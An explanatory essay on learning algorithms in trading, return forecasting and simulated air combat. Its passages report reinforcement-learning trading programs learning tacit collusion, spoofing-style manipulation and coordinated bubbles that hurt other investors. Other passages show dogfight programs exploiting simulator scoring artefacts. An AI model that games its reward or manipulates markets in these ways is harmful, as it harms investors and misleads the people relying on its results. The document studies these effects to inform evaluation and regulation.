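Dou and colleagues explain how the programs could learn this without reasoning about rivals. Early on, while both programs ordered at random, large orders earned more on average, so both began to favour them. Once both regularly placed large orders, prices moved a long way and profits fell to the competitive level. The programs then lowered their estimates of a large order's value, even after a moderate price move, because a large order at that point led back to poor profits. Eventually they ranked small orders higher after moderate moves. When both placed small orders, prices again moved only moderately, so the programs kept placing small orders and profits stayed higher. After a big price move, they still ranked large orders highest, and these orders act as the punishment.

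To check this, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price the wrong way. An order equal to about 0.25 percent of a speculator's average order produced no reaction. Orders of roughly 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. If the programs were simply reacting to prices, larger shocks would have produced larger responses, so they seem to respond only when a shock passes a threshold.

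They also forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the programs received, this punishment disappeared and the profit gain fell to zero. This is the study's best evidence that the threat of punishment kept profits high.

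However, the designers had given the programs exactly the two facts about the past that a price-trigger strategy needs. The March draft says the designers chose these facts partly because they make such a strategy possible. The result is still informative, since any real trading program would receive past prices, but the programs had less to discover than two pricing programs given no hint of what to look for. They rediscovered a theory that was already four decades old.

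### Everyone makes the same mistake

When noise orders are large, the last price is a poor indication of what the other speculator did, so the price-trigger strategy cannot work. The programs still earned higher profits than they would have under competition, because learning from noisy results had made them trade too cautiously.

In an invented example, a large order earns 20 on average and a small one earns 18. Noise affects the profit on every unit, so the large order's results vary more. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unlucky result of −80 lowers the program's estimate for the large order from 20 to 10. The small order now looks better, so the program stops placing large ones, and the low estimate often goes uncorrected. A lucky result of 120 would instead raise the estimate to 30, but the program would keep placing large orders, and ordinary results would bring the estimate back down.

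Occasional random choices can repair the damage, but they do so less reliably when each new result is mostly noise, and the programs make fewer of them over time. Dou and colleagues call the effect "over-pruning", because the programs discard aggressive orders too early. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explained high prices among pricing programs in a similar way, but in trading the market's randomness misleads the programs.

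In the noisy market, the program forced to deviate by trading harder again earned more at its competitor's expense, but this time the competitor did not react. The first program then went back to its small order only because of its own wrong estimate, even though the large order had just earned more.

Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The first, the price-trigger pattern, needs low noise and many information-insensitive investors. When there are few such investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators then have to trade cautiously even when they compete, to avoid revealing what they know, so prices mostly reflect noise whatever its level. The second route, the shared mistake, can arise in any of these markets, although almost every run in the low-noise simulated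 market with many information-insensitive investors ended in the price-trigger pattern.

As noise increased in the simulations, the profit gain first fell because punishment became less reliable, then rose again as the learning mistake became the main cause of collusion. A regulator who made prices harder to read in order to disrupt collusion could therefore stop one kind and strengthen the other. Programs that gave more weight to future profits colluded more in the quiet market, as expected if the threat of later punishment matters, but this weight made almost no difference in the noisy market.

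The effect of adding traders is less clear. The study's theory predicts that in noisy markets, the profit gain falls as the number of speculators rises. The March draft reports that the gain instead rose with more speculators in the simulations, yet describes this result as consistent with the theory. The July version reports that collusion is stronger with fewer speculators under both routes.

### A profitable pattern that no program found

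The noisy-market result is an artefact by the test used in this subject, because repairing the suspected fault removed the programs' restraint. Dou and colleagues made the repair by lowering the learning rate, which bases each estimate on many more trades. When they set the rate close enough to zero, the programs learned to trade aggressively in the noisy market.

Most artefacts fail when someone relies on them, but this one makes money as long as the other program makes the same mistake. In the example, a speculator who cautiously orders 30 units while the other orders 45 earns $13.50, less than the $16 it would earn if both competed. If both programs held back, the profits would be real, but they would not show whether the program had learned to trade well. A fund that looked only at its accounts would still have every reason to think that its program had discovered something, because live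 profits are normally good evidence that a trading strategy works.

The researchers tested whether better software would be a remedy by letting the programs choose their own learning rates as well as their orders. The programs often settled on cruder learning. In a noisy market, either could have exploited its rival by switching alone to a lower learning rate, but if both had switched, both would have lost the extra profit. This finding is odd and worth testing with the kinds of programs that firms actually use, because competition between funds might well push them towards better software.

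Other investors lose money in either case. In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 units on average, nearly all of it from information-insensitive investors, such as people trading on price charts or pension funds buying protection. If the speculators had competed, each would still have earned about 49 units, so most of those investors' loss is the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed. With more noise, the noise traders bore part of the loss. At the highest noise level reported, they lost 125 units, while the information-insensitive investors made a small profit.

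Prices also become less accurate. In the example, the true value is 120 cents above average. The price rises 80 cents when the programs compete and 60 when they hold back, so the error grows from 40 cents to 60. Liquidity falls too, which in this study means the market maker has to change its own holding more when a noise trader's order arrives. The researchers found that more collusion went with lower liquidity and larger pricing errors under both routes.

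### Whether this is collusion at all

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He objected that collusion means secret agreement, but the paper's abstract rules out any agreement or intent.

He has a point about the word "collusion". Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. A lawyer who reads "collusion" as "conspiracy" will misunderstand them. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) will also mislead readers, because nothing resembling a cartel held the programs together in the noisy market.

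The claim in Brown's title is easier to test. Informed traders have always limited their orders to avoid moving the price, and the study's competitive benchmark includes that caution, so even the competing traders in the table stop at 40 units. The programs held back further, and in the quiet market they stopped doing so once they could no longer see past prices. Ordinary caution does not explain this. Brown's view is more persuasive for the noisy market, because people also give up on a strategy after a bad loss, and the July paper concedes that this route may not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term.

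Yang raised more practical doubts in slides for a workshop at IESE Business School, which share the study's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. He asked whether anyone trains a trading program for so long, whether there is enough data, and what happens when market conditions change. These are serious problems, because the programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. The range of possible values and the amount of noise also stayed the same throughout, which is not guaranteed in any real market.

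In the study, the two programs still earned extra profit when they learned at different rates, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. None of the reported tests covered a market whose conditions keep changing.

Yang also asked whether programs whose behaviour matches a theory have truly "learned" it. In the quiet market, the programs learned what to do after each price. Their tables don't represent a rival who might be deterred, but their orders had the effect of a threat, and the result for the investors trading against them is the same as if the threat were deliberate.

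Yang thought the caution itself was likely robust because it had appeared elsewhere. In a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, market makers using Q-learning failed to undercut each other's prices. In Yang's simulation of a currency crisis, speculators using Q-learning attacked the currency less often, so there were fewer crises.

### Evidence from real markets

Nobody appears to have shown that learning programs collude in a real financial market. In slides for the European Central Bank's forum on central banking, Goldstein (2026) says such analysis "is not readily available given data limitations" and presents experiments on algorithms as the way forward. Outsiders can see what each German petrol station charges, but they usually cannot see which fund placed an order, let alone which software chose it.

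The indirect evidence is thin. Dou and colleagues cite research by Chen, Peng and Zhou suggesting that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price charts, as in the simulated quiet market. But a single program with no competitors could profit from them in the same way. The draft also cites a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that machines in high-frequency trading already cooperate without human input, but it gives no data to support this.

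Trading programs that learn are in use. The SEC has approved an order type on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning. Oninvest's *Collusion of robots* cites an estimate by the research firm Coalition Greenwich that about 15 percent of traders at investment firms use AI in their deals and that about another quarter planned to within a year. "AI" can mean many things here, so these figures do not show how many firms run programs that learn their own strategies.

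### Learning to mislead the market

A trading program rewarded for profit has no incentive to avoid manipulation unless its designers add one. Spoofing is a simple example of manipulation. A trader who wants to sell places large buy orders, which make demand look strong. When other buyers raise their prices, the trader sells to them and cancels the buy orders. A program trying random orders could find this sequence and repeat it because it is profitable.

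In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when a market-making program would learn to place misleading orders. It did so more often when it was more willing to carry a large holding, and two such programs could learn to coordinate. Data from Nasdaq suggested that real conditions would allow this, but did not show that any firm's program had done it.

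In a follow-up, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs more ability to plan. The programs learned to buy aggressively together, which drove the price into a bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a crash-like fall. The cautious programs in Yang's currency simulation made crises rarer, so the danger seems to depend heavily on the kind of program.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that periods of market stress bring them more opportunities for profit, and might then act to make such periods more likely. The bubble simulation gives this warning some support, because its programs profited from instability they had caused.

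The American ban on spoofing in futures markets would be hard to apply to such a program because it covers bids and offers made with the intent to cancel them before execution. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so only intent distinguishes spoofing, and prosecutors can look for evidence of it in a trader's messages. A learned policy leaves no messages, and its owner may not know what it does. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is easier to apply because it also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended.

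An examiner could still investigate what an order is for, perhaps by running the program in a simulator where nobody can cancel an order. A program that places buy orders to acquire shares should keep placing most of them, while one that uses them as bait should stop, because it would have to pay for the shares. For the price-trigger strategy, an examiner could repeat the researchers' test with a sudden price move. But there is no comparable test for guilt in the noisy market, where each program is only trading less than it profitably could, and it would be strange to fine a firm for that.

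### Regulators in late 2026

Dou and colleagues point out that America's main price-fixing law also applies to securities trading, where it places the same emphasis on communication and shared intent as in product markets. They add that the law is harder to apply in finance because traders also communicate for legitimate reasons, and this communication is hard to distinguish from collusion.

American regulators have so far done little about learned collusion in trading. The SEC proposed rules on AI in 2023 and, under new leadership, withdrew them in 2025. Those rules dealt with conflicts of interest between financial firms and their customers, so they probably would not have applied to two funds whose programs learned to hold back. Oninvest reports that the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, were discussing new reporting and control rules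 with firms, and that members of Congress had introduced a Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act.

As of October 2026, no financial regulator appears to have penalised a firm because its program learned to collude or manipulate by itself. Goldstein's 2026 slides still present how to regulate such programs as an open question, and suggest that legal rules written for human traders may not suit them. Regulators could usefully start by requiring firms to keep the trained program and a record of the information it received at each trade. Without these, an investigator could not repeat any of the tests that distinguished the two kinds of simulated collusion.

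## Return forecasts that turned out to be familiar

In the noisy simulated market, two programs made extra money without learning to trade well. A forecasting model can similarly make money on real prices without learning to forecast well. In the best-documented case, the model had thousands of parameters, and economists still disagree about whether it learned anything.

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) challenged the usual advice to forecast the stock market with a small model. People give that advice because a model with more parameters than observations can reproduce the past perfectly, including the noise. Kelly and colleagues argued that such models nevertheless predict returns better than simple ones. Their most striking example had 12,000 parameters, fitted to only twelve monthly returns at a time. In a backtest on the American market,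 its forecasts seemed to identify good months for holding shares.

### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

The model starts from 15 monthly figures, including inflation, interest rates, the market's dividend yield and its return in the previous month. To turn these into thousands, the researchers used a technique called random Fourier features. They drew a list of 15 random weights $\omega_i$, multiplied the predictors $x_t$ by them and added up the results. Then they took the sine and cosine of twice that sum, and repeated the process with new weights:

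$$\sin(2\,\omega_i^\top x_t), \quad \cos(2\,\omega_i^\top x_t), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 6000$$

Each feature is an arbitrary wavy function of the predictors, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relationship.

The program then fits a weighted sum to the last twelve returns. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many combinations fit exactly. "Ridgeless" regression picks the combination with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression adds an explicit penalty on large coefficients, so its fit is not exact. The investment is proportional to the forecast, so doubling the forecast doubles the money in the market, and a negative forecast means a bet that the market will fall. A month later, the program drops the oldest month, adds the newest and starts again.

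Very large models work well for images and language, so using them to forecast returns is more plausible than it may seem. Their error on new cases often peaks when they have about as many parameters as training observations, then falls again as they grow, a pattern called double descent.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reran the ridgeless version and matched the original figures. The strategy had a positive alpha, the average return that market exposure does not explain. The t-statistic, alpha divided by its standard error, was 2.81, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance in a single test. The annual information ratio, alpha divided by the volatility of the unexplained returns, was 0.30, which is a small advantage. The t-statistic is roughly the information ratio times the square root of the number of years, so reaching 2.81 took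 about 90 years of data.

The strategy also tended to reduce its investment before recessions, and Kelly and colleagues took this as something the model had learned.

### A weighted average of the last twelve returns

Most of the 15 predictors barely change within a year, and monthly returns are very noisy, so economists normally expect to need decades of data to find a link between them. Nagel therefore worked out what the model does with only twelve months. Write $z_t$ for this month's 12,000 features, $Z$ for the table of features from the training months and $r$ for the twelve returns. The ridgeless forecast is then:

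$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t^\top Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1}\, r = \sum_{k=0}^{11} w_k\, r_{t-k}$$

The 12,000 features affect the forecast only through products of one month's features with another's, and these reduce to twelve weights. The forecast is therefore always a weighted average of the last twelve monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble today's, regardless of whether that resemblance has ever helped to predict returns.

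With so many random features, the similarity of two months $t$ and $s$ is close to:

$$k(x_t, x_s) = e^{-2\,\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2}$$

The double bars are the distance between the two sets of predictors. In an invented example, the distance is 0.3 for last month and 1.0 for a month almost a year ago, which gives similarities of 0.84 and 0.14. If the economy becomes turbulent and both distances double, the similarities fall to 0.49 and almost zero. The final weights also depend on how similar the training months are to each other, but they follow the same pattern. Recent returns count most, so the program invests more after the market has risen, a strategy traders call momentum. When the predictors are volatile, all the weights shrink and the program invests less.

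Nagel then wrote down a simple strategy with both properties:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\sigma_x^2} \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{12-k}{78}\, r_{t-k}$$

The latest return gets a weight of 12/78, or about 15 percent, and the oldest gets 1/78. Dividing by $\sigma_x^2$, the average variance of the predictors over the twelve months, reduces the investment during volatile times. The factor of 0.05 only makes the positions similar in size to the complex model's.

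Nagel compared the two strategies on the real data and on two altered versions. In one, he added artificial movements to the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. In the other, he kept the returns and randomly reversed the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises. These reversals destroy most of the predictors' information about future returns but preserve their slow movement and volatility.

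| Information ratio | 12,000 features | Simple momentum formula |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The complex model scores 0.26 here instead of 0.30 because Nagel left out a rescaling step that can create a little false predictability. It did almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones. When the returns reversed, it kept betting on momentum and lost money. The loss was not quite statistically significant, but a model that had learned momentum from the original data should have stopped using it when the pattern was gone.

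On the real data, controlling for the simple strategy's returns removed about two-thirds of the complex model's alpha and lowered the t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. The remaining third could be noise or a little real forecasting ability. The retreat before recessions also has a mechanical explanation, since the weights shrink whenever the predictors become more volatile. In *AQR's hard to believe study spurs clash* (2025), a news report on the dispute, Nagel says the mechanical rule "happened to work well by luck". Almost all the gains came before 1980.

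Momentum is one of the best-known trading strategies, so the model's rule is at most a rediscovery. Even that term is generous, because this method would have produced a momentum rule from almost any twelve months of slow-moving predictors. The pricing programs, by contrast, arrived at punishment because it was profitable.

### The reply and later evidence

At least six papers had challenged the original findings by August 2025, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). Two of the original researchers replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025) that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or results.

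One of their objections to Nagel, according to Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, is that his formula was not an existing strategy. He derived it from the complex model after seeing how that model behaved. This is a fair point about novelty, and Nagel says that volatility-timed momentum in the overall market is not a well-known effect. But it does not address the experiment with reversing returns, which tests whether the model learned the rule.

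Kelly and Malamud also tested the model on artificial predictors and did not reproduce its success. Nagel replies that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the feature he thinks drives the strategy's timing.

Other critics questioned how the researchers had measured performance. The researchers had run the model with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results. Jonathan Berk of Stanford objected that no investor could have earned this average Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk). When Daniel Buncic of Stockholm Business School averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud responded that an average of many small models is itself a large model. That is true, but it makes "complexity" harder to test, because the success of small models then counts as evidence for large ones.

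Guo and colleagues avoided the argument about Nagel's formula by comparing the model with a much older benchmark, the plain average of the last twelve returns. They also added an intercept to the model, a constant that doesn't depend on the predictors. With the penalty that Kelly and colleagues had favoured, the model's trading returns then had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the plain average, and no significant alpha beyond them. After 1975, neither strategy significantly outperformed the market.

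Their theory also shows why a larger model can look better when there is nothing to learn. Let $\gamma$ be the number of features divided by the number of months, and $\sigma^2$ the unavoidable error from noise. If the features are useless and $\gamma$ is above 1, a ridgeless model adds roughly this much error in an idealised setting:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}$$

With 24 features and 12 months, $\gamma$, the ratio of features to months, is 2, and the useless features double the total error. With 12,000 features, $\gamma$ is 1,000 and they add only 0.1 percent. The model improves because its forecasts add less error, not because it has found a signal.

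The model is also less flexible than its number of features suggests. When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty each month, the typical twelve-month model was about as flexible as an ordinary regression with two and a half parameters. In almost half of the months, the penalty was set to the highest value available, which reduces the forecast to the plain average.

Their case is weaker against the original version, which had no intercept. After they adjusted for the plain average, that version still had a t-statistic of about 1.8 or 1.9 over the full period, just short of the usual threshold. They attribute its performance to predictors whose averages had not been subtracted, because such predictors can partly stand in for the missing intercept. Most of the performance disappeared when they subtracted those averages.

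Large models may still be able to forecast returns. Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion" in his June 2025 draft, but wrote in his August version that there are still good reasons to expect large models to do better when they have enough data. A related model that used individual companies' characteristics did much better with 360 months of training data than with 12, which he accepts as a sign of real learning.

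Longer records include years when the market may have worked differently. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) attributes forecast error to an overly simple model, too little data, and a changing market. A longer training window provides more data but can increase the error from market changes. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, finds that when the relationship between predictors and returns weakens after training, a model with random features needs a larger penalty, and adding features worsens the damage from that weakening. His portfolios, built with a penalty chosen in this way, still did substantially better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. This result favours large models, but it does not show that they found more than momentum or an average.

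### The best of a thousand backtests

Guo and colleagues also objected that an investor in 1931 could not have known which penalty would work best over the next 90 years. Choosing settings after seeing the results makes a backtest look better than it should, and the problem grows with the number of choices.

The usual measure of a strategy's performance is the Sharpe ratio:

$$SR = \frac{\text{average return above the interest on cash}}{\text{standard deviation of that excess return}}$$

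A strategy that earns 8 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The American stock market had a ratio of 0.51 between 1931 and 2020.

A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by chance. The standard error is about $1/\sqrt{Y}$ for $Y$ years of data, so for five years it is 0.447. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 independent strategies, none with any skill, on five years of data. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best strategy will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45, almost three times the market's long-run ratio.

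If the firm had tested only one strategy, the chance of getting such a result without skill would have been about 6 in 10,000, so the record would be strong evidence of skill. It is no evidence of skill when the strategy is the best of a thousand. A longer record would make chance results less impressive: with 20 years of data, the best of a thousand useless strategies would have a ratio of only about 0.72. Real strategies often resemble each other, which also lowers the highest ratio expected by chance.

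David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. It compares the observed ratio with the best one that luck would be expected to produce. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives that threshold for $N$ trials as:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

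Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $g$ is about 0.577, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3 SR + \tfrac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

Both ratios must be per period, such as per day, and $T$ is the number of periods. The denominator allows for lopsided returns ($\gamma_3$) and extreme gains and losses ($\gamma_4$). The result is between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly require at least 0.95. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the strategy will make money.

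In the example, the formula gives an annual threshold of 1.46, so the best of the 1,000 strategies gets a deflated ratio of about 0.5. With daily data and well-behaved returns, it would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to reach 0.95.

But the correction works only if the researcher reports the number of trials honestly. If the firm reported ten trials instead of 1,000, with the same variance, the threshold would fall to 0.70 and the useless strategy would barely pass. Even an honest researcher may not know how many other people have tried similar ideas on the same prices.

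### Strategies proposed by language models

A language model can propose and test a hundred strategies before anyone sees a result, so it becomes more important to count how many were tried. Gencay, an independent researcher in Stuttgart, built a system that does this automatically. It also prevents leakage, where a backtest uses information that was not available at the time of the trade.

The language model assembles each strategy from a menu of features, such as the price change over a chosen number of days, and can't write its own code. Software checks every choice. Nothing on the menu uses future prices, and a signal calculated on one day can affect holdings only from the next day. In the main experiment, the model was given results from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test. Every strategy went through the same testing program, which recorded it in a ledger and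 used the total as $N$.

To show that adjusting for the number of trials does not correct for leakage, Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the early period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Testing on the later period could not reveal the leak because it was present there too.

The system can't remove what a language model learned from its training text, which may include accounts of how markets behaved in the test years. The strategies failed even though any such accounts would have helped them.

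OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed 100 strategies for American shares. GPT-4.1 also searched for strategies for trading 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The table shows the best strategy from each search, with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index for comparison.

| | Sharpe ratio, search period | Sharpe ratio, later period |
|---|---|---|
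| GPT-4.1, shares | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shares | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| S&P 500 fund, same years | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| S&P 500 fund, same years | 0.42 | 0.85 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy for shares was contrarian and combined recent price movements with unusual trading volume. After 102 recorded trials, its deflated ratio was 0.86, below the threshold of 1.21, so it had already failed before the later data arrived. Over the four years of later data, it gained 4.7 percent, while an equal investment in all the shares gained 40.8 percent.

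In the experiment with 39 funds, only buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero over the nine later years, whether the money was in the S&P 500 fund or split equally among all 39. A portfolio with random weights gained 23 percent in the same period, so a profit on new data does not by itself show skill. Gencay also tested his own gold trading system, which had gained 34 percent in its first decade. Over the next nine years it lost 13 percent, while gold itself gained 257 percent.

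The study is better evidence against trusting unadjusted backtests than against the strategies. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all led to the same kind of strategy, which buys or sells when volatility jumps. All five made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as holding the shares. None passed the correction for trials. But a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to reach a t-statistic of 2, so a four-year test would usually miss it. The S&P 500 fund's ratio of 0.67 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.3 over those four years.

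The search was also narrow. The prompts suggested standard ideas such as momentum and reversal, and the only features available were calculated from prices and trading volumes. A language model with other data might find something less familiar. But earlier claims for such models have not held up well. Gencay cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that retested published strategies on more than 100 shares and other assets over two decades and found that most of the strategies' reported advantage disappeared.

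### What outsiders can learn about real funds

Investment firms run a test every day that a backtest can't replace, which is live trading, but they publish very little of what they learn. Bryan Kelly is a professor at Yale and head of machine learning at AQR Capital Management, a large American investment firm. AQR's *Can Machines Time Markets* (2024) argues that larger models time the market better, and Kelly was still arguing for bigger models at an industry conference in 2026, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*. The firm's own paper is not independent evidence, though the research may still be right. AQR does not appear to have published audited results that isolate the contribution of such models.

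The strongest public record belongs to Medallion, a fund that Renaissance Technologies runs mainly for its own employees. In 2020 the economist Bradford Cornell calculated that it had earned an average of about 63 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a losing year. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that record. But Cornell took the returns from a journalist's book, and they do not show how much of the profit came from signals that a machine found, how much from fast, low-cost trading, and how much from borrowed money. Medallion may well have strategies that nobody else had considered, but outsiders cannot check.

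A strategy does not have to meet any public standard before a fund commits money to it. A protocol that Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz published in 2019 gives some idea of what careful investors ask for. Researchers who follow it state an economic reason for a strategy before testing it, record everything they try, and include realistic trading costs. Requiring a reason guards against lucky backtests, but it also works against unfamiliar strategies, since the most original ones may be those that nobody can yet explain. A fund that does not want to reject these strategies can first trade them with a small amount of money, which also shows the actual trading costs.

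Funds have good reason to keep their signals secret. If competitors learn that a signal predicts a rise in a share, they will buy the share earlier and push up its price before the first fund can profit. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found in 2016 that returns from 97 published predictors of share prices were 58 percent lower after publication, although part of the fall came from luck in the original results. Public evidence is therefore biased towards strategies that no longer work or never did. Databases of hedge fund returns have a different bias, because reporting is voluntary and a fund can stop when its results are poor or when it no longer wants new investors.

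A fund could provide better evidence without revealing its strategy by publishing a cryptographic hash of its forecasts each day and releasing the forecasts years later. This would prove that the fund had not used hindsight. It would also have to say at the start how many sets of forecasts it was registering. Otherwise, it could register a thousand and release only the best.

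## Aircraft, cooling plants and fusion reactors

Engineers can publish more about their strategies than funds do, because a better way to run a cooling plant keeps saving energy after others learn of it, while a trading signal can lose its value. Engineers can also test a strategy much sooner than doctors can, since a cooling plant's electricity meter shows the saving within days. For aircraft and fusion reactors, they can first train a program in a simulator based on well-understood physics.

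A program trained in a simulator may find a strategy that works only because the simulator leaves something out. Simulated air combat is a good case for studying this problem because test pilots have since flown with similar programs in a real fighter.

### Five dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between eight teams' programs for flying an F-16 in close-range combat against another aircraft. The winning program, Falco from the small company Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against an F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek praised Falco's skill "in this limited environment".

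Fighter pilots learn to get behind an opponent, who then can't shoot back. Falco often flew straight at its opponent instead and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Training rules forbid this. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not shoot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 is exactly head-on.

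DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the match from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Falco won with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost.

The scoring helps to explain why the attack worked. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within about one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet:

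$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

Suppose two aircraft fly at each other at 750 feet per second each. They close at 1,500 feet per second and cross the 2,500-foot scoring range in 1.67 seconds. Damage averages 0.5 units per second over that range, so a program that keeps its aim throughout does 0.83 units of damage. An opponent whose aim is good only half the time does roughly half as much. In a head-on pass, both sides therefore take the same risk, and the one with the steadier aim wins. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco won many of its fights against Lockheed Martin's program in the fractions of a second when the other aircraft's aim slipped.

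The simulator made such aiming much easier than it would be in the air, because it gave each program the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed program, found by accident that tiny differences in its outputs could turn a win into a loss. The same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, which is far less than the error of real sensors. The program acted 50 times a second, and these differences sometimes accumulated enough to change the result.

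The simulator also removed the danger. An aircraft could lose by taking damage or by flying below 1,000 feet, but Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for collisions in the contest's scoring. Banger said following the training rules had given him habits that Falco could exploit, such as a reluctance to fly where he might hit something. This can't be the whole explanation, since Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke the limits.

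Lockheed's program, which came second in the contest, also beat an F-16 instructor 5–0, with shots from head-on and from the side. Its designers could trace these shots to the reward. The program switched between three policies, one of which earned points for getting behind the opponent, as pilots recommend. The other two earned points for aiming at the opponent whichever way it was facing, so they learned to attack from every side. The fact that two teams' programs found the same tactic is less encouraging than it would normally be, because both had trained in the same simulator with the same scoring, much as the sepsis policies had learned from the same hospital database.

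Javorsek himself told The Next Web (2020) that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. Retraining the programs with realistic sensor errors and a heavy penalty for collisions would test this, but no team appears to have published that experiment.

The tactic wasn't new, however much of its advantage was an artefact. Training rules forbid head-on attacks, so pilots had presumably thought of them, although the Center for Public Integrity called Falco's plan "unimaginable for human pilots". The rules are there to protect people, so there is less reason to apply them to an aircraft with nobody on board. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot in combat. The attack might be useful there if real sensors are good enough to aim it.

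### Learned programs in a real fighter

Learned programs first flew a real fighter, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights by September 2023, when the aircraft first fought a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programs began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring, an attacker does 0.4 units of damage per second at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so the real attacks stopped short of the distances that scored highest in the simulator.

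The AlphaDogfight winner had not learned the rules that keep pilots safe, as The Washington Times (2024) notes. For the X-62A, engineers wrote safety algorithms and sometimes revised the flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code in all. They also fed flight data back into the simulator so the programs could learn from it. Chief test pilot Bill Gray told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until a program flies.

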